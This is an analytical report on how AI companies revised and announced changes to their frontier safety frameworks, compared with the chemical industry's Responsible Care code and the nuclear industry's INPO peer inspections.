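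|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
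| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, between two drafts of February 2025 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

The entries for xAI are blank because there is no account to measure its 88 material changes against. Leaving those changes out of the overall rates makes the industry look better than it is. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 per cent and the lenient rate to about 43 per cent.

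Zhu could measure direction for all twelve revisions, because that only requires comparing the old and new texts. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230, which is 75 per cent (70 to 80). (The rows of Zhu's table add up to 307, but the discrepancy makes no practical difference.) No single company accounts for the result, since leaving out each of the seven in turn gives a share between 67 and 78 per cent.

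In three revisions, less than half of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings. The share was 38 per cent in Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and 46 per cent in Meta's second version. xAI's revision of December 2025 changed only four existing commitments and weakened one of them.

Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54), and 74 per cent of outright removals were silent.

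### Lists, prose and redlines

By the strict rate, announcements in ordinary prose were more complete than lists of changes, at 70 per cent (62 to 77) against 61 per cent (55 to 67), but this difference could easily be chance. Three of the eight revisions had prose accounts. There are 56 ways to choose three revisions from eight, and in 13 per cent of them the gap is at least as large as the real one.

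Longer explanations don't seem to be much more complete either. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 but, on the strict reading, didn't mention two thirds of the changes. Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 words and clearly identified 14 of 27 changes, the best result of any company.

Zhu suspects that the number of separate items matters more than the length. Companies that listed more items tended to omit less, with a rank correlation of −0.58. But bigger revisions need longer lists, and the correlation shrank to −0.13 when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes. With only eight revisions, both correlations are weak evidence.

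Zhu traced one case in full, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, to check that a redline leaves no change silent. Of 61 commitments, Anthropic had weakened four and added one. The redline marked all five changes. On the strict reading, two of the five would have been silent if Anthropic had published only the change log and version history.

This case also shows a limit of redlines. Anthropic had presented version 3.1 mainly as a clarification, and readers of the redline would have had to work out for themselves that four commitments had become weaker. The redline contained 15 marked passages, six of them editorial, and Anthropic did not say anywhere whether two of the five material changes made its commitments stronger or weaker.

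### Oversight or image

Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps, both from research on organisations. One is "structural secrecy", an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Work in a large organisation is so specialised that nobody sees how small deviations add up. At an AI company, the people who write the change log would describe the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest.

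The other explanation is "decoupling", which Zhu takes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan and from Nils Brunsson. An organisation that decouples shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. A company doing this would advertise new safeguards and say little about the promises it had loosened.

The direction of the silent changes helps to separate these explanations. If the omissions are accidental, strengthenings should go unmentioned about as often as weakenings, but if the company is protecting its image, weakenings should go unmentioned more often. Zhu therefore thinks the gap between 70 and 52 per cent fits decoupling better, but stresses that it does not establish motive, since the people who write change logs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

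The evidence for decoupling is weak. On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, since companies failed to mention 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings. They were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention, which could still be a way to protect their image, since "adjusting the update cadence" sounds better than "reviewing the framework half as often". But companies also failed to identify 62 per cent of their additions clearly, and a company trying to look good would surely have advertised those.

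The gap holds in seven of the eight revisions with an account, but it is less consistent than that sounds because some comparisons involve few strengthenings. OpenAI made only two, and Anthropic made four in version 3.0. Zhu's data also can't rule out a more mundane explanation, that some changes are easier to list than others. A new report or committee has a name, whereas a narrower scope may come down to two missing words.

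### Problems with the count

A Claude model first coded the entries using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the others, changing one. To test the results, Zhu ran the model three more times and re-examined all 249 entries on which any run disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model then coded those entries again without seeing the earlier answers, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

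Zhu was the only human coder. The checks show that Claude models apply Zhu's rules fairly consistently, but they are much weaker evidence that the rules are good or that the answers are correct. All the models are also made by Anthropic, whose two traced revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes with an account. Their coding doesn't seem to favor the company, since both revisions have among the highest shares of weakening in the study. Still, using a few human coders would have been a better test.

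Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between coders and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The two other Claude models agreed with Zhu at 0.92 or higher on whether a change was material and on what had happened to the commitment. They reached only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change, partly announced it or made it silently, which is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

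Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or only partial, which determines the strict rate. But the disagreements partly cancelled out, and the other models' strict rates in the sample were 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's 58. The lenient rate changed much more, falling from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mostly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced.

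The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. A company's one vague sentence about a topic can count as three silent changes if Zhu has split that topic into three commitments. When Zhu instead counted whole sections of a framework, and gave a company credit for a section if it had announced any change there, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent. Readers of these accounts probably miss the substance of roughly half to two thirds of the changes, though a more exact figure would be hard to defend.

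Other readers have noticed the same gaps without using a coding scheme. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the second version of OpenAI's framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and warned: "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete."

Some of the codes depend on which new passage Zhu treats as the successor to an old one. Zhu pairs Anthropic's original promise to pause with a passage in version 2.0 that let Anthropic use interim measures until the required safeguards were ready, and codes the change as a silent weakening. The interim measures gave Anthropic a way to avoid pausing, but they had to provide the same level of assurance as the required safeguards, and a promise to pause lasted through version 2.2. Another coder could reasonably have decided that Anthropic qualified the promise but kept most of it.

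A bigger problem with the 75 per cent figure is that it excludes additions, which Zhu counts separately. Companies added 173 commitments in the twelve revisions. If additions count as strengthening, weakenings make up only 48 per cent of all material changes. Meta alone added 57 commitments, and its revision looks far stricter when they are included.

Including the additions distorts the result in a different way, because a new commitment may be unrelated to the one the company dropped. Both calculations also weight every change equally, so dropping a commitment to pause counts no more than dropping one item from a list. Some of the 230 changes are mixed, and the share is 70 per cent if they are excluded.

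The count supports the conclusion that when companies edit promises they have already made, they usually loosen them. It can't show whether the frameworks as a whole have become weaker, because that depends on which promises matter most.

Zhu's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because Zhu treats each change as independent even though the changes in one revision have the same authors and often the same cause. The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has done a similar count for the codes of other industries, so 64 per cent may be unusually bad or ordinary.

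### How outsiders catch the edits

The Midas Project's Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' policies, was recording unannounced edits before Zhu tried to measure them. It also records apparent breaches, which comparing policy texts would not reveal. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, gives the example of xAI, which in August 2025 set a limit on dishonesty that required a score below 50 per cent on the MASK test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

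Publicity can at least get a company to clarify what it meant. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website a set of voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them. Until he spoke, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had withdrawn the commitments or only edited its website. The commitments were not part of Anthropic's framework, but changes to a framework raise the same difficulty.

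METR also indexes the companies' documents in *Published company policies* and compares the companies' policies with one another in its survey of common elements. The survey shows when a company promises less than its rivals, but not when it promises less than it did a year ago. METR has compared versions over time for one of its own documents, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies. The comparison sets the August and November texts side by side, and METR added a section for a change log to the later one.

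Edits are hardest to catch when a company makes them without changing the version number. Two people can then hold different documents with the same name and have no reason to suspect it. Zhu found nine replaced files, and most of the changes were harmless. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's name in one, and OpenAI fixed punctuation in another. In August 2025, xAI removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for an AI safety institute, from a list of organisations with which it had identified topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu did not count this change as material because the list was part of a statement about the past.

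The only material differences were in Meta's version 1.1, which Meta had replaced by 28 March 2025 without changing the version number. The original covered models that "match or" exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Meta deleted those two words, so a model that only equalled the frontier was no longer covered. The trigger for withholding a model had referred to a catastrophic outcome, and Meta changed this to a "threat scenario". Both edits affected which models the rules would stop. Zhu could find them because the Internet Archive had kept copies.

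### What a change log can do

A change log is a decent guide to the topics of a revision and the only place where a company is likely to explain its changes. On the lenient reading, someone who looked up every topic mentioned in the logs would find about 70 per cent of the changes. But the logs do not reliably show which way a commitment moved, and a topic they leave out may still have changed.

A redline leaves out no changes, because software produces it and nobody has to decide what to mention. But it gives no reasons and covers only one document. When Anthropic moved its plans for security audits into its compliance document, a redline of the main policy would have shown the deletion but not where the plans had gone. Company accounts did little better with such moves. On the strict reading, six of the eight relocations in Zhu's count were silent.

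Neither tool is much use if the company takes down the old text. Anthropic's compliance document has a detailed change log covering four versions since December 2025, but the company's portal held only the latest version when Zhu collected the files, so readers had no way to check the log.

Companies also choose which revisions to redline. Anthropic has redlined five of its eight revisions, but not version 3.0, which made 86 material changes. Anyone with both files can make a redline, but outsiders can't produce the company's own statement of which changes matter, the direction of each one and the reasons for it. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction. California and the European Union already require companies to explain their revisions, but the strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions before California's law took effect in January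 2026 and 67 per cent in the five since.

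## The chemical industry's Responsible Care, which added outside audits late

The chemical industry's voluntary code, Responsible Care, is about forty years old, much older than any AI framework, and researchers have had time to measure whether the companies that signed it behaved any better. The American version ran for about 17 years before the industry's trade association made outside audits compulsory. Studies of the years that followed found no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

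### A promise made to save a reputation

In the early 1980s, Dow Canada surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by the image of the whole industry. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), Dow and other large producers concluded that they could not protect their reputations by behaving well on their own.

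The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but members did not have to sign it. Some held back because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it as a standard after an accident. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association then made the statement a condition of membership and formally launched Responsible Care in 1985. It later added six codes of practice with 152 elements and gave new members three years to put them in place.

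The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version in 1988. Its members ratified it in October 1989, promising to follow ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified practices but not the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

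### Why the American association neither audited nor expelled

Each American member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

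There were understandable reasons for this. Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, and the board that would have imposed them was made up of chemical company executives. Officials of the Canadian programme told Moffet and colleagues that expulsion can also backfire, because the remaining companies lose their influence over the one that leaves but are still damaged by its next accident.

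These are reasons to avoid penalties, but not inspections. The Canadian association began independent inspections in 1994, after pressure from members of its advisory panel, which was made up of outside experts and campaigners. Each inspection team included industry experts, a representative of the panel and someone from the local community. The association also asked one company to leave because it was not doing the required public outreach. The Americans could probably have had outside checks ten years earlier than they did.

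It is hard to say how much the Canadian checks achieved. Members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999 while increasing their output. But legal limits and government programmes contributed to the cuts, and there is no comparison with companies outside the association. Membership also did not guarantee good conduct. In 1995 one member, Tioxide, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws.

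### Whether a code without penalties attracts poor performers

A company that joins a voluntary code benefits from the code's good reputation before it has done any of the work. Companies with bad records benefit most, because they face the most pressure from campaigners, courts and regulators. If outsiders cannot tell which members follow the code, a poor performer can be protected from that pressure without paying for improvements. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join, and moral hazard when members reduce their efforts after joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, which arises because much of the harm from one company's failure falls on the whole industry.

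Other scholars thought a code could work without formal penalties, because chief executives might shame each other into improving, members might come to share new values, and leading firms might teach the laggards cheaper ways to cut pollution. King and Lenox tested which of these views fitted the American programme.

They studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, dividing the pounds released by the smallest spill that would require an emergency report. A hundred pounds of arsenic, which has a threshold of one pound, counts as 100, while the same weight of isopropyl alcohol, with a threshold of 5,000 pounds, counts as 0.02. They compared each plant's total with the total they expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

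Responsible Care members polluted more than comparable non-members and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, though the gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had "fallen victim to enough opportunism" that it included too many poor performers and did not make them better.

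King and Lenox's evidence that the code attracted dirty companies is weaker than the usual summary suggests. The trade association was founded in 1872 and required all its existing members to take part in Responsible Care when it adopted the programme. Most of the dirty members of 1990 had therefore joined a lobby group before it had an environmental programme. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, which fits the theory that the code attracted them. But so were the companies that left, and King and Lenox found no sign of polluters rushing into the programme or clean companies abandoning it.

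The same mechanism could affect any common pledge with no penalty for ignoring it, including the Seoul commitments on AI.

### What membership did to pollution and accidents

Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes its effect hard to measure in any study. The programme will look less effective than it is if companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, and more effective than it is if they join when they are about to clean up anyway.

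To address this, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between members and non-members. In this comparison, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox advised caution about claiming that membership did harm, and were more confident that it had not helped.

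Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve the problem by looking for reasons a company might join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local regulators forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less, because membership covers all of its plants and some of the work would already be done. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes when pressure elsewhere makes Dow more likely to join, membership is the probable cause.

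The method fails if a company's plants affect each other in some other way. Dow might use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. Or it might move dirty production to Louisiana, which would make the programme look harmful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on the assumption that this doesn't happen, but such checks cannot rule out every link between plants.

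A working paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent. The final version, published in 2013, used 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, the exact figure deserves little weight. But both versions agree with King and Lenox that the early programme did not make its members cleaner.

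The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted work accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent, when they used pollution rules as an outside reason to join. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents before the association required any outside audit.

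A possible explanation is that companies had their own reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion is expensive and makes the news, whereas few outsiders notice if a plant's emissions fall more slowly than they could have. A voluntary code could then help companies do what they already want, without getting them to do much else.

### How certification replaced the codes

In 1996 the American association introduced voluntary peer reviews of members' management systems. The reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. The association made a larger change in 2002, when it announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

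Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that the old codes had lost much of their purpose. Laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the activities in the codes in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. Companies that had put all the practices in place had nothing further to aim for and began to distance themselves from the programme.

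Many customers also pushed their suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO* describes the association's response, a combined audit for ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. According to Quality Digest, no company wanted another audit, but most members came to believe that certification would improve their performance and take the programme beyond what the law required.

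Academic criticism also seems to have played a part. Andrew King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, that the industry at first resisted his research with Lenox but then responded constructively. He cites a federal government report that says their work contributed directly to the reform.

The association made its checks stricter and dropped the detailed codes in the same reform.

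| Matter | Original American programme | After the 2002 reform |
|---|---|---|
| What members must do | Follow six codes with more than 100 practices | Run a management system covering similar areas, plus security |
| Who checks | The company itself, with voluntary peer review from 1996 | Accredited auditors, at headquarters and a sample of plants |
| How often | Every year | Every three years |
| Required level of emissions or accidents | None | None |

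Dropping the codes mattered less than it would have in 1988, because the law now required three quarters of what was in them. For the rest, members no longer had to follow a list of specific practices, but they did have to plan, act, check the results and correct mistakes. This gives a company more freedom, but an outside auditor now checks that it has such a system and that the system works.

Responsible Care's auditors certify procedures. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) notes that the program requires managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train staff and inform the community, but does not specify any technology or level of safety. A plant with high emissions can therefore pass if it has a sound process for setting and reviewing its own targets. An outside audit of an AI company could have the same limit if the auditor checked only whether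 the company followed its own framework.

### Emissions and accidents after 2005

The arrival of compulsory certification gave researchers a better test than they had had before. They could compare how members' plants changed after 2005 with how non-members' plants changed over the same years:

effect of certification = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes only that the two groups would have followed the same trend without certification, even if they differed at the start. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, applied it to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They also used instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join, much as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had done. They found that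 certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average.

Their 2013 draft, based on a slightly different sample of 935 plants, shows how easily a simpler analysis could have made the programme look successful. Average emissions fell by about 58,000 pounds more at members' plants than at other plants. But members' plants were much dirtier to begin with, and a few very large plants dominate an average measured in pounds. Emissions at a typical plant fell by about 46 per cent among members and 50 per cent among non-members, a difference that was not statistically significant.

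In the draft, members' emissions fell faster than non-members' in 2009 and 2010, which is slight evidence of a delayed benefit. But those years followed a financial crisis that could have affected the two groups differently. The study may also miss some of the effect, because companies knew from 2002 that audits were coming and could have started to improve before 2005.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same approach to accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found that certification had no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were, even after accounting for companies' choice to join. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. If the earlier estimates are right, members may also have made the easier safety gains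 before certification began.

Outside certification has looked more useful under ISO 14001. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But companies seek that certificate voluntarily, so those that get it may be more committed to improving, and this is difficult to correct for fully. The American Chemistry Council required every member to be certified, including the reluctant ones, so its results are probably a better guide to what happens when an association imposes procedural audits on a whole industry.

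### The industry's reply

When Lenox criticised the programme again in 2002, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council replied that the criticism concerned a programme that no longer existed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), he pointed to the new management system, a compulsory security programme with outside verification, and recognition from that year's United Nations summit in Johannesburg. His objection to judging the reformed programme by data from the 1990s was fair, but it became much weaker once Vidovic, Li and their colleagues had studied the years after 2005.

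King became more positive. In his Tuck article he wrote that the industry had changed the programme's leadership, added outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members, and that his newer research suggested these steps were working. But the paper he mainly relied on was published in 2005, the year certification began, so it could not have measured the effect of the compulsory audits. Vidovic and colleagues read the same paper as showing that outsiders can take ISO 14001 certification as a sign that a company is trying to improve, but that certification is not correlated with lower emissions.

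The association could also expel members for failing to comply, but Vidovic and colleagues wrote in 2013, eight years after certification began, that it had never done so.

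## Nuclear plant operators' inspections of one another

American nuclear utilities have inspected one another for more than four decades through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit they founded in 1979. A utility that refused to take part could lose its property insurance. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program was lenient by comparison. Nuclear plants have become much safer and more reliable since 1979, but federal regulation also tightened in that period, so it is hard to tell how much the inspections contributed.

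### Why the utilities let each other in

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, concluded that plants needed to do more than meet the legal requirements. It wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

The utilities founded INPO that year. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, says they did so two months after the inquiry's recommendation, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says they incorporated it before the inquiry's final report. By then, the chief executives had realised that they could deal with regulators and poor plant performance better together than alone.

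*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book, is the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and it presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' belief that a disaster at one plant would hurt them all. Officials told Rees that before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, every company had a selfish reason to want the country's worst-run plant inspected, and to get that, it had to accept inspectors at its own plants.

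Utilities also took fairly little commercial risk in letting one another's engineers inspect their plants. Most American utilities were then regulated monopolies selling power in their own territories, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant could not use the knowledge to take its customers.

### From inspection to insurance premium

The Deepwater Horizon commission described the system as it worked around 2011, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

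The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it wanted plants to do better than the rules required. It has since added continuous monitoring of plant data, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an American Nuclear Society interview with an INPO executive.

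INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At the conference dinner, in front of everyone else, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

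Utilities also paid less to insure sites with top grades. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to the plants and the cost of replacement power. NEIL is a mutual, so the utilities it insures own it and share the cost of a badly run plant. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and no utility ever tried. Finding another insurer would have been hard, because NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage" in the country, according to the ratings agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

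INPO has no legal authority of its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses plants and can fine them or shut them down. INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant. The NRC's resident inspectors also read INPO's evaluations, but under rules from 1990 they may not keep copies or base regulatory action on them, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

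### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became the standard example of INPO's power over a poor performer. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described the history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, John Austin, included the letter in a submission to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the company's top executives. It returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. That evaluation listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and he thought the company's response was defensive. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the grade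 to 4.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received information that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. People interviewed by the company alleged that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some time, and that some had played video games or held paper-ball fights. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

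The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate said instead that the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. They reported what they saw to management, and when nothing changed they went to the NRC. Pate's account is more believable because he had every reason to credit INPO. In 2011 a grade of 5 from INPO was supposed to trigger a shutdown, but Peach Bottom had still been operating more than a year after receiving one.

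INPO had more influence once the reactors were idle. At the company's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators, but INPO, the panel and the NRC all thought the real fault lay at headquarters. INPO rated the plant 5 again that autumn. When its team presented the findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

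Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to the board. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable for it. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism became public.

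The reactors restarted in May and December 1989, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the shutdown's cost to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine that was then the largest in the NRC's history.

People in the industry concluded that INPO had "a great deal of clout", but its private grades and letters had failed to change the management for more than two years before the shutdown. Insurance does not seem to have helped much either. In 1984 NEIL made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of the company's insurance, yet none of the 31 events in Pate's chronology is an action by NEIL. The executives gave way only after the regulator had closed the plant and the criticism was no longer private. INPO probably contributed most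 by telling the board, with the authority of people who ran such plants themselves, that its executives were to blame.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's work

By 2011, plants were having far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and running more efficiently. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported that the rate of collective radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its 1980s level, and concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped".

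*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Utilities had their own financial reason to avoid shutdowns. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Some of the improvement might therefore have happened without INPO, although plants would have found it harder to learn from each other's mistakes.

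Comparing members with non-members, as researchers did for the chemical industry, would be a better test, but every nuclear utility belongs to INPO. The obvious rival explanation is government regulation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the new regulations and tougher enforcement that followed the accident, and traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify each plant's faults.

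INPO has the best claim to credit for improvements in management. Rees grouped the Kemeny Commission's main recommendations under four themes, which the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists as management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. Professionalism is harder for a regulator to require than equipment such as a second pump.

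NRC staff also told GAO that INPO's early evaluations were more comprehensive than the NRC's own special inspections of plant management. The NRC carried out ten of those special inspections in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year from 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. The staff's opinion is good evidence that INPO's inspections were thorough. The cutback means that INPO replaced some government oversight, so its net effect was smaller than its inspections alone would suggest.

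### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped over. Leaking coolant had left boric acid on the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, held back the water inside. GAO (2004) called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

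The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage had been preventable. Plants had reported corrosion from leaks for more than 30 years. The industry and the NRC had considered this particular danger in 1993 but judged it unlikely because they expected someone to notice a leak in time. The task force blamed the plant, the NRC and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on what other plants had learned.

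The failure also reflects badly on INPO, whose job includes analysing problems at one plant and warning the others, although the task force did not single it out in these findings. Visiting engineers are good at noticing that a plant is worse run than their own, but they are probably much less likely to question a belief that their own companies share. In this case, the industry's technical groups had supplied the reassurance and the regulator had accepted it.

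The NRC also hesitated, although it was a strong regulator. In late 2001 it prepared an order to make Davis-Besse shut down for inspection by 31 December, but then let the plant run until 16 February 2002 in return for extra precautions.

### Grades the public cannot see

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. It told GAO that plant staff would be less candid if the reports were public, and that utilities would become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements. The argument is plausible, since inspectors depend on people admitting mistakes. But Philadelphia Electric's executives were defensive for years even though the reports were private.

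Confidentiality also reduced what the public learned from the government. INPO and the NRC both warn plants when a problem at one could occur at others, but only the NRC publishes its warnings. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already told the industry. One concerned a type of relief valve that had been wrongly set at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices whether or not INPO had sent its own.

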